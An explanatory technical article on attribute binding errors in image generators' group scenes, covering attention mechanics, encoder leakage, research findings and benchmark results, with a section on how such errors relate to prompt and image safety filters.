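# Why image generators mix up people's attributes in group scenes, and what this means for safety filters

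## How a generator turns a description of several people into a picture

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. These programs are now ordinary consumer software. In *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported about 4 billion new images a week across its products. Today's generators usually depict a single person well, but they are less reliable with several people and may give one person's hair or clothes to another, draw the same face twice, or leave somebody out. Researchers call the task of giving each requested attribute to the right person *attribute binding*.

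Binding errors frustrate anyone who wants a particular picture. They may also matter for safety filters, the classifiers and rules that block prompts or finished images, because some rules depend on which person in a picture has which attribute.

A harmless prompt can illustrate most of the process: "a tall grey-haired woman in a red coat beside a short young man in a blue suit". It has two subjects, meaning requested people or objects, each with a height, a garment and a colour.

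### From words to pixels

The first component, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. The vector for "suit" therefore partly reflects the "blue" next to it and, less usefully, the "red" earlier in the sentence. Generators use different encoders. Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator that many studies in this field rely on, uses CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. DeepFloyd IF, another open generator, uses T5-XXL, which learned from text alone.

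Both are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. In training, developers add noise to images and the network learns to remove it. To generate a new picture, the network starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, typically over a few dozen steps. Many diffusion models do this on a compressed version of the picture and expand it to full size at the end.

*CoBind* (Chen, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three rough stages. Early steps largely settle the layout, so for the example prompt two upright shapes appear, one taller than the other. In the middle steps, the shapes acquire boundaries and attributes, such as grey hair or a blue suit. The last steps add texture, such as the weave of the coat. If the early layout has room for only one figure, a second is usually hard to add later. The paper is a draft that still lacks its final results,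 so the three stages are best read as a description of the process, not a measurement of it.

The prompt influences every one of these steps through an operation called cross-attention. Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, write it in the standard form:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), f = AV

Each position in the unfinished picture supplies a query vector (a row of Q), and each token supplies a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The network scores the query against every key and divides each score by the square root of d, the number of entries in each key. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output f is the weighted average of the token values.

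In an invented example, the weights at a position where the woman's coat is forming might be 0.5 for "coat", 0.3 for "red" and 0.02 for "blue", with the remainder spread over the other words. That position becomes part of a red coat. If "red" and "blue" each got 0.16 instead, the colour would be unpredictable. Since the weights must add up to one, more weight for one word always leaves less for the others.

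Nothing in the formula records that "red" belongs to "coat", and Chen and colleagues point out that the generator has no explicit mechanism for tracking which attribute belongs to which subject. It makes the coat red when "red" and "coat" happen to get high weights in the same part of the picture, as they mostly do in simple scenes. Parts of the picture also exchange information through attention, which helps keep the lighting consistent but can also spread attributes from one subject to another.

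### Reference images and single-model systems

Words can't specify a particular face, so many systems also accept reference images, which are pictures of the people the generator should reproduce. An image encoder turns each picture into vectors, which guide generation alongside the text. *MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for groups, in which the user uploads one picture per person, often adds a picture of the background, and writes a long prompt with a separate block for "Subject A", "Subject B" and so on.

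This makes the task harder in one respect. If the user uploads a photograph of the woman and asks for her to be laughing, the generator has to change her expression without changing anything else about her or copying anything from the photograph of the man. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises users to identify each input by number and purpose (subject, style, clothing or background), which suggests that the system does not always match inputs to their purposes correctly without help.

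In newer systems, the part that processes language and the part that draws are less clearly separate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator built into GPT-4o in 2025 as autoregressive. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, as a chatbot produces a sentence, with each piece depending on the prompt and all the earlier pieces.

Other designs keep diffusion but merge the components. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes HiDream-O1-Image, which processes text tokens, task conditions and the pixels being generated in one shared network. The system that accompanies *MUSE* (2026) is a hybrid, in which a model that processes both images and text guides a separate diffusion network through two channels. One carries fine detail, including detail from reference images, and the other carries a compact set of vectors representing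 the overall intent of the instructions.

Some commercial products add a planning step. The GPT-Image-2.6 guide lists a "complexity" setting that controls how much the model plans before it renders. A plan could specify who wears what, which should help with binding, but the model still has to apply each part of the plan to the right region of the picture.

Companies often keep secret how the best-known image generators are built. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that OpenAI declined to say whether its Images 2.0 model uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture. Researchers can inspect Stable Diffusion's attention weights step by step, but with a closed product they can only count mistakes in the pictures. Any explanation of why a closed product makes those mistakes is therefore partly extrapolated from older open models.

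### What the finished picture may show

| Outcome | In the example |
|---|---|
| Correct binding | A tall grey-haired woman wears the red coat; a short young man wears the blue suit |
| Misbinding: an attribute appears, but on the wrong subject | The woman's coat is blue and the man's suit is red |
| Leakage: an attribute meant for one subject also influences another | The woman's coat is red, and so is the man's suit |
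| Omission: a requested subject is missing | The woman stands alone |
| Repeated face | The clothes are right, but both people have the same face |

Misbinding and leakage are easy to confuse, and Trusca and colleagues illustrate each with objects. Given "a golden car and a red watch", a model might draw a golden watch and a red car, which is misbinding because each colour is on the wrong object. Given "a golden ingot and fish", it might draw a golden ingot and a goldfish, which is leakage because the ingot's colour has spread to the fish as well. Errors can also combine, as when the man is missing and the woman wears his blue suit under her red coat.

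Tian and colleagues use slightly different terms for pictures made from reference images. A *swap* is an exchange between two people. *Blending* is a mixture, such as a jacket halfway between two jackets. *Dominance* means that one reference's features appear on several people, and a repeated face is often an example. *Drift* means that a person resembles neither their own reference nor anyone else's. It is a failure of likeness unrelated to the other people in the scene.

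Telling drift from interference takes some care, because people may look alike to begin with. Two brothers in a generated picture will resemble each other even if nothing has gone wrong. Tian and colleagues therefore start from real group photographs, have generators reconstruct them, and subtract the resemblance that was there all along:

Δ[i, j] = S_gen[i, j] − S_gt[i, j]

S_gen[i, j] is the similarity between generated person i and real person j, and S_gt[i, j] is the similarity between real people i and j. Suppose the real woman and the real man score 0.2 for facial similarity, and the generated woman scores 0.5 against the real man. The difference of 0.3 means generation has moved her face towards his. If she looks less like the real woman but still scores 0.2 against the man, her face has only drifted. The researchers calculate this separately for face, appearance, pose and expression,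 and set the cut-offs for errors by comparison with human judgements.

### Attributes that nobody specified

The example prompt doesn't specify the woman's skin colour and build, the man's hair, their shoes or the street behind them. A picture can't leave these blank, so the generator fills them in from patterns in its training data, often in stereotyped ways. A detail filled in this way is a *default attribute*. It may well be objectionable, but it isn't a binding error, because the prompt didn't assign it to anyone and so it can't have ended up on the wrong person.

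OpenAI measured defaults of this kind with prompts that don't mention gender, such as "a doctor" and "three construction workers". For prompts about individuals, 79% of the people GPT-4o drew were male, compared with 86% for OpenAI's earlier DALL·E 3. For prompts about groups, the figures were 56% and 61%. OpenAI also ran each prompt 20 times. GPT-4o drew more than one gender across the 20 runs for 46% of the individual prompts and all of the group prompts. These results don't show that the model stereotypes less when it draws groups, because a picture of three workers offers more chances than a picture of one for a second gender to appear, and the two sets of prompts described different things.

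Defaults can also cause misbinding. Trusca and colleagues observe that models often give objects their most common attributes, and gold is a more common colour for watches than for cars. In their example, the prompt specified everything, but the model still put the colours on the wrong objects because of patterns in its training data.

A single picture doesn't always show which kind of failure occurred. Suppose the young man in the blue suit comes out with grey hair, though the prompt gave grey hair to the woman and didn't mention his. Her grey may have leaked to him, or the generator may have filled in grey by default. Researchers can test this by comparing many pictures of him alone with many pictures of him with the woman. If he has grey hair in 2 of 100 solo pictures and 20 of 100 pictures with her, her presence in the prompt is the likely reason. Without this comparison, researchers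 can count odd results but can't tell much about their causes.

### Where safety filters sit

Developers can intervene in three places, and large companies use all of them.

A prompt filter runs before the picture is generated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request against policy, followed by a second check on all text and images that go into the generator. An image filter runs afterward, when a model examines the finished picture and can withhold it from the user. Other safeguards change the generator itself. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in the training data, and it has trained some models to answer a prohibited request with a harmless picture.

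OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test of 3,112 prompts designed to produce violating images. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, marked 685 of the results as violations. The image filter caught 87.3% of those and the prompt filter caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%, missing 27 images.

In "thinking" mode, which relies more on the safeguard inside the model, only 6.7% of images violated policy, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. The filters caught a smaller share of the remaining violations, 87.5%, perhaps because training had already prevented the easy cases. Even so, the share of safe outcomes was almost the same, 99.2% in thinking mode and 99.1% in the ordinary mode, so a lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean a less safe product.

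A filter's position matters in group scenes because a prompt filter can only check what the user asked for. Suppose a rule bans pictures of men in red coats. The example prompt follows the rule, so the prompt filter lets it through. If the generator then puts the red coat on the man, the picture breaks the rule, and only the image filter can still catch it.

Whether a filter blocks the faulty picture for the right reason depends on the kind of result it produces. A *whole-image label* covers the entire picture and doesn't record which person it concerns. A crude filter of this type, triggered by the presence of a man and a red coat, would block both the faulty picture and the correct one. A *per-person check* produces a separate result for each person it finds, so it could block only the faulty picture, as long as it separates the two people properly, which it may fail to do when one has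 an arm around the other.

Companies increasingly filter images with vision-language models, which take images and text and answer questions about them. Such a model may give the whole image a single label, but that label may well depend on who is wearing what. The label alone doesn't let anyone check whether it does.

The classifier that OpenAI applied to uploaded photographs in 2025 gave each whole image one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, or photorealistic child. By design, it labeled a photograph with both an adult and a child "photorealistic child". One label was enough to enforce OpenAI's rule at launch against editing photographs of children, because it made no difference which person was the child. The classifier found 97% of the photographs in the child category, but about one in five of the images it put there did not belong, a trade-off that OpenAI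 chose out of caution. When a photograph of four adults is labeled "photorealistic child", the label doesn't identify which face caused the mistake. The published error rates also don't separate group photographs from portraits.

### Two open questions

A generator would be more likely to make a mistake in a scene with more people even if the people had no effect on one another. If it gets each person right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that everyone is right is 0.9 to the power of the number of people, which is 81% for two people, 66% for four and 43% for eight.

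The first question is whether additional people in a scene interfere with one another or only provide more opportunities for error. Interference is the stronger claim. In a picture of a man and a woman, it would mean that the generator gets the woman wrong more often than when she is alone, or that her errors consist of the man's attributes. Size complicates the comparison, because four people in a frame have smaller faces than one, and each face may come out worse just because it has fewer pixels.

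The second question is whether these errors also affect safety decisions. The generator could produce a combination that wasn't in the prompt, so the prompt filter had no chance to block it. The image filter could also mix up people's attributes in the pictures it examines. OpenAI breaks down its results for Images 2.5 by policy area (sexual content, hate, violence and so on) and not by the number of people in the picture, so the results don't show whether safety decisions are less reliable for pictures of two people than for pictures of one.

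## How attributes pass from one person to another inside the model

A generator could apply the red from the woman's description to the man's suit at several stages. The text encoder could mix the two descriptions before image generation begins. Attention could then draw on the wrong description or the wrong part of the unfinished image. Associations from training could also outweigh a prompt that asks for something unusual.

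The evidence for these mechanisms varies in quality. Some of it is correlational. For example, when two animals come out looking alike, the network's internal activity for the two also overlaps, but something else might cause both. Interventions are more informative because researchers change only one thing inside the model and see whether the picture changes. Most of the experiments use animals, fruit or road signs, so applying their results to people usually takes a further inference.

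### Mixing in the text encoder

Some mixing is useful, because the meaning of "bat" depends on whether it appears near "cave" or "baseball", but a word can also pick up meaning from an unrelated part of the prompt.

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, devised a way to find out what an individual word's vector contains. They run the whole prompt through the encoder and keep only the vectors of one item, meaning a word or fixed phrase. They replace all the other vectors with padding, the filler that encoders add to bring every prompt to the same length. If hᵢ is the encoder's vector for token i, pᵢ is a padding vector and S is the set of tokens to keep, the generator receives:

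t̃ᵢ = hᵢ if i is in S, and pᵢ otherwise

The generator then draws whatever the remaining vectors describe. The vector for "pool" alone produces a pool table when the prompt is "a pool by a table", but a swimming pool when the prompt has a chair instead. As a control, the researchers also encode each item without the rest of the prompt. If a second item appears in the picture made from the full prompt's encoding but not in the control, its meaning must have entered the vector during encoding.

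They applied this test to 15,950 pairs of items, using Flux-Schnell, the fast version of an open generator called Flux whose main text encoder is T5-XXL. Meaning passed from one item to the other in about 11% of pairs. Some of that is desirable, since "old" should influence "man". After setting aside pairs that belong together in this way, they counted unintended leakage in 6.5% of instances. These rates are rough because a vision-language model judged the pictures, and it matched human judgements in only 81% of the cross-item cases that people checked. Its mistakes could account for a fair part of such a small effect.

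T5 usually keeps items apart. In "a green dog", the vector for "dog" contains no visual trace of green, and the generator has to combine the two words later. T5 is therefore unlikely to be the main reason a man's suit turns red in Flux, although it may be the reason in some prompts.

When the encoder does mix items, the effect can be large. The researchers collected 110 prompts in which the context makes an ambiguous word's meaning obvious but the generator still gets it wrong. For example, given a prompt for a standing zebra near a city bus station, the generator draws a zebra crossing. In 93% of these prompts, the ambiguous item's vectors produced the wrong meaning even when the generator received nothing else from the prompt, so the mistake was already in the encoder's output.

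The researchers then encoded the ambiguous item with only its own modifiers ("standing zebra") and put the resulting vectors back into the full prompt.

| Model | Leakage before replacement | Leakage after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Flux-Dev | 79% | 20% |
| Flux-Schnell | 94% | 14% |

This is strong evidence of a cause, because the rest of the prompt and the image-making network stayed the same. However, the starting rates don't describe ordinary use, since the researchers chose prompts that fail. The errors also concern the meanings of words, such as a zebra becoming a crossing, which is a different kind of mistake from giving one person's coat to another.

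One of their examples is closer to the problem of mixing up people's attributes. The generator drew a fashion runway when prompted for a businesswoman on a runway, and an airport runway when prompted for a businessman. Using only the vector for "runway" gave the same results, so the person's gender had altered the encoding of the place. Replacing that vector put the businesswoman at an airport. The same technique would work on the woman in the red coat and the man in the blue suit. If the vector for "suit" alone produced a red suit, the error would come from the encoder. Otherwise, it would have to arise later.

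### Why the order of the prompt can matter

CLIP, the text encoder in the Stable Diffusion family, is more prone to some of these problems because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the example prompt, the vectors for the man's suit can contain information about the woman's coat, but not the other way round.

In *TIE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 220 pictures generated from prompts with two coloured objects. Every picture contained both objects, but the second had a missing or misplaced attribute considerably more often than the first. If that pattern holds for people, the last person in a long description is the most likely to appear without their hat or with someone else's.

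To find out why, the researchers measured how widely each word's information spreads across the entries of its vector. They call this quantity token entropy. With d entries in a vector c, each entry's share is its absolute size divided by the total, and the entropy is:

pⱼ = |cⱼ| / Σₖ |cₖ|, H = −(1 / log d) Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Entropy here is 1 when all the entries are equally large and lower when a few dominate. Later words had higher entropy, even when the researchers compared the same noun in early and late positions. The average difference was small (0.0033) but consistent. Words whose objects or attributes went missing or got mixed up also tended to have higher entropy.

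This evidence is correlational, but the researchers also changed the vectors directly. CLIP's vectors all point partly in a shared average direction, and those of high-entropy words are closer to it. When the researchers rotated words' vectors towards the average, without changing their length, the share of requested objects and attributes missing from the images rose from 27.3% to 35.7%. Rotating them away reduced it to 22.3%, and rotations of the same size in random directions made almost no difference. A word whose vector is too close to the average apparently gives the generator too little information.

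A further experiment located the step at which an attribute's information spreads to other words. When the researchers hid an attribute from the other tokens in CLIP's first layer, the rate of attribute loss rose by 58.5 percentage points. Hiding it in a middle layer added only one point. Hiding words such as "a" and "and" in the first layer changed the encoder's output far more but added just 1.5 points, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result. Hong and colleagues conclude that the first layer helps to establish which attribute belongs to which object. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it counted attributes that went missing, not attributes that moved to another object, such as a coat's red appearing on a suit.

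Hong and colleagues have weaker evidence on pairing itself. Attention in the first layer separated correct pairs ("red" and "coat") from incorrect ones ("red" and "suit") with a score of about 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But adjectives usually stand next to their nouns, and accounting for the distance between words lowered the score to between 0.62 and 0.66. Much of what looks like grammar in this layer is just proximity, which could be a problem for prompts that describe a person over several clauses.

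CLIP also gathers the meaning of the whole prompt in the token that marks the end of the text. When Kaplan and colleagues gave SDXL-Turbo, a fast Stable Diffusion model, only that token's vector, 62% of the pictures matched the prompt, compared with 73% for the full set of vectors. *STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a single end-of-text token was enough to produce a man riding a bicycle. When the prompt describes two people, that vector contains both descriptions, and the generator uses it for both people. Attributes could plausibly leak between people this way, although neither experiment measured leakage.

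The two 2026 analyses report conflicting results on entropy. Zhang and colleagues found it higher for words near the start of a prompt, whereas Hong and colleagues found it higher for attributes and objects mentioned later. The two groups may have calculated entropy differently. The rotation experiment doesn't depend on which group is right, but entropy isn't yet a reliable sign of failure.

Omissions have at least two causes. Flux's encoder comes from a language model, and Kaplan and colleagues used that model to describe items missing from the picture, giving it only the encoder's vectors. The description was correct in 67% of cases. For a missing tuba, for example, the model described a musical instrument played by blowing into a mouthpiece. In these cases the encoder had represented the item correctly, but the network that makes the picture failed to draw it. In the other third, the encoder's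 representation was poor.

Content from a reference image can also enter the text vectors. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) studies transformers in which text tokens draw on an uploaded picture during generation, and finds that padding tokens absorb some of the picture's content. Since padding tokens aren't tied to any person in the prompt, they could become another place where features mix when the photographs show two people, but that would need a separate test.

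### Attention to the wrong person

Even when the encoder keeps two descriptions apart, each part of the picture still has to draw on the right one. The softmax function from the attention formula turns each score s into a weight w:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

In a simplified example that treats each person's clothing as one phrase, the right phrase, "blue suit", scores 2 at a position where the man's jacket is forming, and the wrong one, "red coat", scores 1. Their exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 10.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so more than a quarter of the text information reaching the man's jacket describes the woman's coat.

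The weights depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 3 would give the right phrase 95% of the weight, and a gap of zero would split it evenly. Softmax never reduces a weight to zero unless something blocks the connection completely, so a little of the wrong description gets through, though usually too little to notice.

The arithmetic also suggests how a larger group could cause interference. If the right phrase still scores 2 but three other people's clothes each score 1, its weight falls from 0.73 to 0.48. With seven others, it falls to 0.28. The wrong phrases together now outweigh the right one, even though no two people have become harder to tell apart. Real networks repeat this calculation across many layers and attention heads (parallel copies of the operation, each with its own scores), and training can widen the gaps between scores, so these numbers are only an illustration.

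To find out why the gap is small, Dahary, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) examined the query vectors of Stable Diffusion's unfinished pictures in *Be Yourself*. They generated animals separately, then together, and plotted the queries in two dimensions. Even when the model drew the animals separately, a kitten's and a puppy's queries overlapped slightly, and a hamster's and a squirrel's were thoroughly mixed. When the model drew each pair in one picture, the puppy got a kitten's raised ears and triangular nose, and the squirrel got the hamster's pink feet.

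Similar subjects produce similar queries, which produce similar scores. The kitten and the puppy overlapped in every layer the researchers examined. A lizard and a piece of fruit overlapped only in the highest-resolution layer, apparently because their surfaces have a similar texture. A pair like that may exchange spots or colours but is less likely to exchange body parts.

Attributes can also leak without involving the words, through self-attention, which links parts of the picture to each other. Dahary and colleagues generated a picture of a crab and a frog and found that an eye drew on the other animal's eye, and a leg on the other animal's legs. Both animals came out with a crab's colour and a frog's toe pads. Switching off self-attention between all similar areas isn't a good solution, because the network also uses it to make the picture coherent.

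Two people should be a hard case by this account, because they have matching eyes, hands, hair and sleeves. A query from the man's sleeve should score well against both "blue suit" and "red coat", since both describe clothing that covers an arm. A dog and a bench both have legs, but the dog's face has no counterpart on the bench, and a query from its fur should score poorly against "wooden slats". This reasoning goes beyond the animal experiments, but Dahary and colleagues include one example with human figures. They prompted SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, for three shop mannequins, each in a different garment, and it combined the fabrics, colours and shapes of the three.

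The researchers blocked attention between subjects by setting the relevant scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights exactly zero. With the block, the animals in their examples kept their own features much better. When the researchers removed it from the main part of the process, a requested red lizard became a turtle and a puppy became a kitten. This is causal evidence, but it consists of a few pictures, with no leakage rates with or without the block. Some leakage remained even with the block, which the researchers attribute to inaccurate outlines of the subjects and imperfect steering of the layout.

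Trusca and colleagues tested a similar intervention. They asked people whether any part of an object had the other object's colour, and people said yes for 64.9% of objects from Stable Diffusion and 73.0% from DeepFloyd IF. Restricting each colour word in DeepFloyd IF to the areas where its own noun had a strong influence reduced this leakage to 60.6%. The restriction didn't change the text encoder, so the 12-point drop must come from attention. But most of the leakage remained, so stray attention from colour words is only part of the problem, or the restriction was often applied to the wrong areas.

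Subjects may also draw on one another more in larger groups. *Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (2024) compares how strongly a subject draws on the other subjects and on the background, per token. With two subjects, the figures were 0.1168 for the other subject and 0.1037 for the background, a difference of about 13%. With three, they were 0.1360 and 0.1001, a difference of about 36%. The paper calls this strong evidence that subjects attract one another. The result is suggestive, but nobody changed the attraction to see whether the mixing changed too, and two characters may attend to each other more than to the background simply because they look more alike.

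Zhang and colleagues give the example of a man riding a bicycle and a woman walking a dog. The areas that respond to the words for each person are visibly entangled when one prompt describes both people, but not when each person has a separate prompt. This comparison shows less than it seems to, because a prompt about one person contains no words about a second person to cause entanglement. The example does illustrate the problem in group scenes, where an activity or a possession can pass from one person to another as easily as a colour.

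Most of this work covers Stable Diffusion, its relatives and DeepFloyd IF, which use separate layers for attention to the text and attention within the image. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a newer design, the multimodal diffusion transformer, in which text and image tokens exchange information in a joint attention operation. This operation still uses softmax, so phrases could still compete, but the layer-by-layer findings from older models may not apply.

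### Associations that override the prompt

A model can also parse a prompt correctly and still draw something more typical. Trusca and colleagues prompted several models for yellow grass and a silver fence, and all of them got the colours right. When the researchers swapped the colours, only the versions they had modified did.

This is one example, chosen to illustrate the point. The paper's larger test contains 100 pairs of descriptions with their attributes switched, but the researchers report a single accuracy figure for both versions together, which doesn't show how much worse the unusual combinations are. They also chose objects that occur with both attributes in a large collection of labelled photographs, so many of the switched versions aren't unusual.

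*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) traces such a conflict in a transformer's attention. When asked for a woman writing with a dart, the model gave her a pen. Both "writing" and "dart" influenced the area around her hand, but "writing" had more weight there. The attention maps alone don't establish that this caused the pen to appear, but the example fits the softmax account, in which a familiar word can leave too little weight for an unfamiliar one.

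The researchers also tested a prompt for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday. The model produced a night scene with a moon, because it associates howling wolves and bats with night. When they started with "dog" and "bird" in the prompt and changed the words to "wolf" and "bat" partway through generation, the model drew the right animals in daylight. The association with night had taken effect in the early steps, when the model was settling the overall scene.

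In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) examined Flux's internals in more detail. They trained a simpler substitute for parts of the network, which breaks its activity down into features that people can interpret. One feature is active wherever the picture is red, whatever the object. The researchers then calculated which earlier features raise its activity and which lower it. For a white stop sign, features on the words "stop sign" raised the red feature's activity more than features for "white" lowered it, and the sign came out red.

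The test of this explanation used eight prompts with unusual colours and 30 pictures per prompt under each condition. An annotator judged the pictures without knowing which condition produced them.

| Features the researchers suppressed | Requested colour appeared | Object became unrecognizable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red in the picture | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red in the picture and three associated text features | 82.1% | 13.8% |

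This is the best evidence that learned associations cause colour errors. When Mazur and colleagues chose the three text features by a simpler method, based on which features tend to be active with red, the requested colour appeared 76.7% of the time, and the difference from 82.1% wasn't statistically significant. The result therefore doesn't depend much on how they traced influences. The result was similar in Flux-Dev and weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

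The intervention failed for a blue strawberry, destroying the fruit in all 30 pictures. For some objects, the usual colour seems to be part of how the network represents the object.

When a prompt describes two subjects, it becomes possible for them to exchange attributes, whereas a stop sign that turns red hasn't taken its colour from anything else in the picture. If a prompt asks for a young man with grey hair beside an old woman with black hair, an association between grey hair and age could lead the model to give her the grey hair and him the black. Trusca and colleagues' example of a golden watch and a red car suggests that such exchanges happen with objects, but the colour experiments in Flux didn't measure them.

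*FairFlow* (2026) applies a related analysis to stereotypes. It uses causal tracing, a technique for finding which layers a result depends on, to look for "semantic binding hubs" in multimodal diffusion transformers, and it builds on earlier findings that a few layers matter far more than the others. This work is more relevant to images of people than the stop sign examples are. But when a stereotype fills a gap in the prompt, the model is adding a default attribute, and knowing which layers attach it to a person doesn't tell us how an attribute moves between two people.

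### When the model decides who gets what

The work on Flux also helps to explain why binding errors are hard to repair late in the process. Flux-Schnell makes a picture in four steps. Mazur and colleagues calculated what share of the influence on 20 image features came from the text at each step. The share averaged 89.9% in the first step and 5.4% in the last, when nearly all the influence came from the picture itself.

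An intervention confirmed that the timing matters. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while doing so in the last two steps removed it from none of 36. If red has spread from the woman to the man's jacket by the halfway point, the words "blue suit" may no longer do much to correct it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed the same trend but kept using the text for longer, so the point after which the text has little effect probably varies between models.

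Repair methods often take timing into account. For example, the method in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) adjusts 300 of Flux-Dev's 1,368 attention heads, and only during the first half of image generation.

Mazur and colleagues also found a hint of how correct binding works. They gave Flux a prompt with a red house on the left and a blue car on the right, then switched the positions. A feature for the word "left" contributed to the red feature in the picture under the first prompt, and a feature for "right" did so under the second. Suppressing the "left" feature in the first prompt mirrored the composition. The network therefore seems to connect a colour with a place, at least when the prompt assigns one. A prompt that says only "beside" doesn't assign places, and a crowd has more people than "left" and "right" can distinguish.

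This evidence is incomplete. The interpretable features accounted for only 46% of the activity that the researchers wanted to explain in the image features. Their method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can trace information from the woman's description to the man's jacket but can't explain why her description got so much weight there. The softmax example doesn't explain that either.

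### How much applies to closed models

The interventions above were all done on open models, but Kaplan and colleagues also ran a behavioural test on Nano Banana, a closed model from Google. They replaced the misleading context in their 110 ambiguous prompts with something neutral. For example, they changed a prompt about bats flying over a baseball stadium so that the bats flew over a football stadium. If the model drew the animals correctly only above the football stadium, they counted a leak.

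Nano Banana leaked on 26% of the prompts. That is much lower than the rates for Flux, but the two tests used different criteria, and a random failure on the original prompt could also count as a leak. The rate rose to 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading context. One would expect this pattern from a system that processes text in one direction, like CLIP and most chatbots, but it doesn't prove that Nano Banana works that way.

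Encoder mixing is therefore the only proposed cause with direct evidence from a closed product, and that evidence concerns ambiguous words. The findings about CLIP's end-of-text token may not apply to systems that use a large language model to interpret the prompt. Competition in attention is likely to be more general, because autoregressive transformers also use softmax attention, but a well-trained model may keep the gaps between scores wide enough that errors are rare. Learned associations should affect any model trained on pictures of the world, but researchers have to measure how often they override an explicit instruction in each product.

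The neutral-replacement test could also work for people. Researchers could generate many pictures from the prompt with the woman's red coat and the man's blue suit, then change only her coat to green in the prompt and generate many more. If his suit sometimes came out red with the first prompt and green with the second, the colour must have come from her description. If his errors stayed the same, they would more likely be defaults or random mistakes. The test requires no access to the model's internals, only enough pictures to distinguish a real difference from chance.

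## Tests that increase the number of people in a written prompt

Researchers can look for interference by asking a generator for two people, then three, then five, and counting the mistakes. Most generators do worse as the group grows.

### The decline to expect without interference

If errors are independent and each person is correct with probability p, all n people are correct with probability pⁿ. At 95% per person, that is 81% for four people and 70% for seven. A drop in the whole-image score is evidence of interference only if it is steeper than this.

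Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey of how generators handle prompts with several requirements, express the comparison as a ratio:

ρ = F / F_ind

The ratio ρ is F, the measured success rate, divided by F_ind, the success rate expected if errors were independent. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a lower ratio means interference. The survey applies ρ to combinations of counting, spatial relations and negation, but it works equally well for people. If a generator gets 60% of four-person pictures right when independent errors would give 81%, ρ is 0.74.

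The baseline is slightly too low because prompts vary in difficulty. Suppose p is 100% for half the prompts and 80% for the other half. The average is 90%, which gives a baseline of 66% for four-person pictures, but the true figure is 70% because the easy prompts never fail. A score below the baseline is therefore fairly strong evidence that individual people come out worse in larger groups, but it doesn't show whether the cause is leaking attributes or something else, such as smaller faces.

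In *TIAM*, Grimal, Le Borgne and colleagues (2024) tested objects and found that adding a second one to the prompt lowered success far more than independent errors would. They asked several generators for "a photo of" one or two objects from a list of 24, made 64 images per prompt and checked the results with an object detector. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a single object 98% of the time, so independent errors would give both objects in 96% of pairs, but it produced both in only 41%. DeepFloyd IF produced a single object 99% of the time and both objects 62% of the time. In Stable Diffusion's pairs, the object named first appeared 80% of the time and the second 60%, both less often than an object requested alone.

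Colours were also less accurate with two objects, but they were unreliable even with one. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the right object for 95% of single-object prompts that specified a colour, but only about 45% of those objects had that colour. Unusual combinations, such as a green giraffe, were especially hard. Results also depended heavily on the random noise that generation starts from, and some starting noise gave better results across many different prompts. A test that makes one image per prompt can therefore give a misleading result by chance.

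### One to five people

*MultiHuman-Testbench* (Borse, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test built around people. It starts with 100 prompts in which everyone does the same thing and 25 in which people do different things, all adapted to different group sizes. Each version is paired with three sets of faces, for a total of 5,550 face images and 1,800 samples with one to five people each. The generator receives the faces in some tasks and only the text in others.

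The researchers say the face set contains no minors, so the test can't show whether generators mix up the ages of adults and children. But a model estimated the ages, and the youngest bracket nominally starts at 16.

The test has four main measures:

- Count accuracy is the share of images in which a face detector finds exactly the requested number of faces.
- Identity similarity compares the generated faces with the reference images.
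- A preference score estimates how much people would like the image and how well it fits the prompt.
- An action score comes from a vision-language model, which answers questions about what the people are doing.

The table gives count accuracy for text-only prompts. The figures in brackets are what independent errors would produce, calculated from each model's three-person result.

| Model | Three people | Four people | Five people |
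|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 25.0% | 12.8% (16%) | 7.4% (10%) |
| RV-1.5 | 52.5% | 20.3% (42%) | 11.5% (34%) |
| SDXL | 44.0% | 30.7% (33%) | 23.5% (25%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 61.0% | 45.6% (52%) | 28.8% (44%) |
| OmniGen | 64.0% | 29.0% (55%) | 33.2% (48%) |
| Flux-Dev | 66.9% | 57.0% (59%) | 46.4% (51%) |

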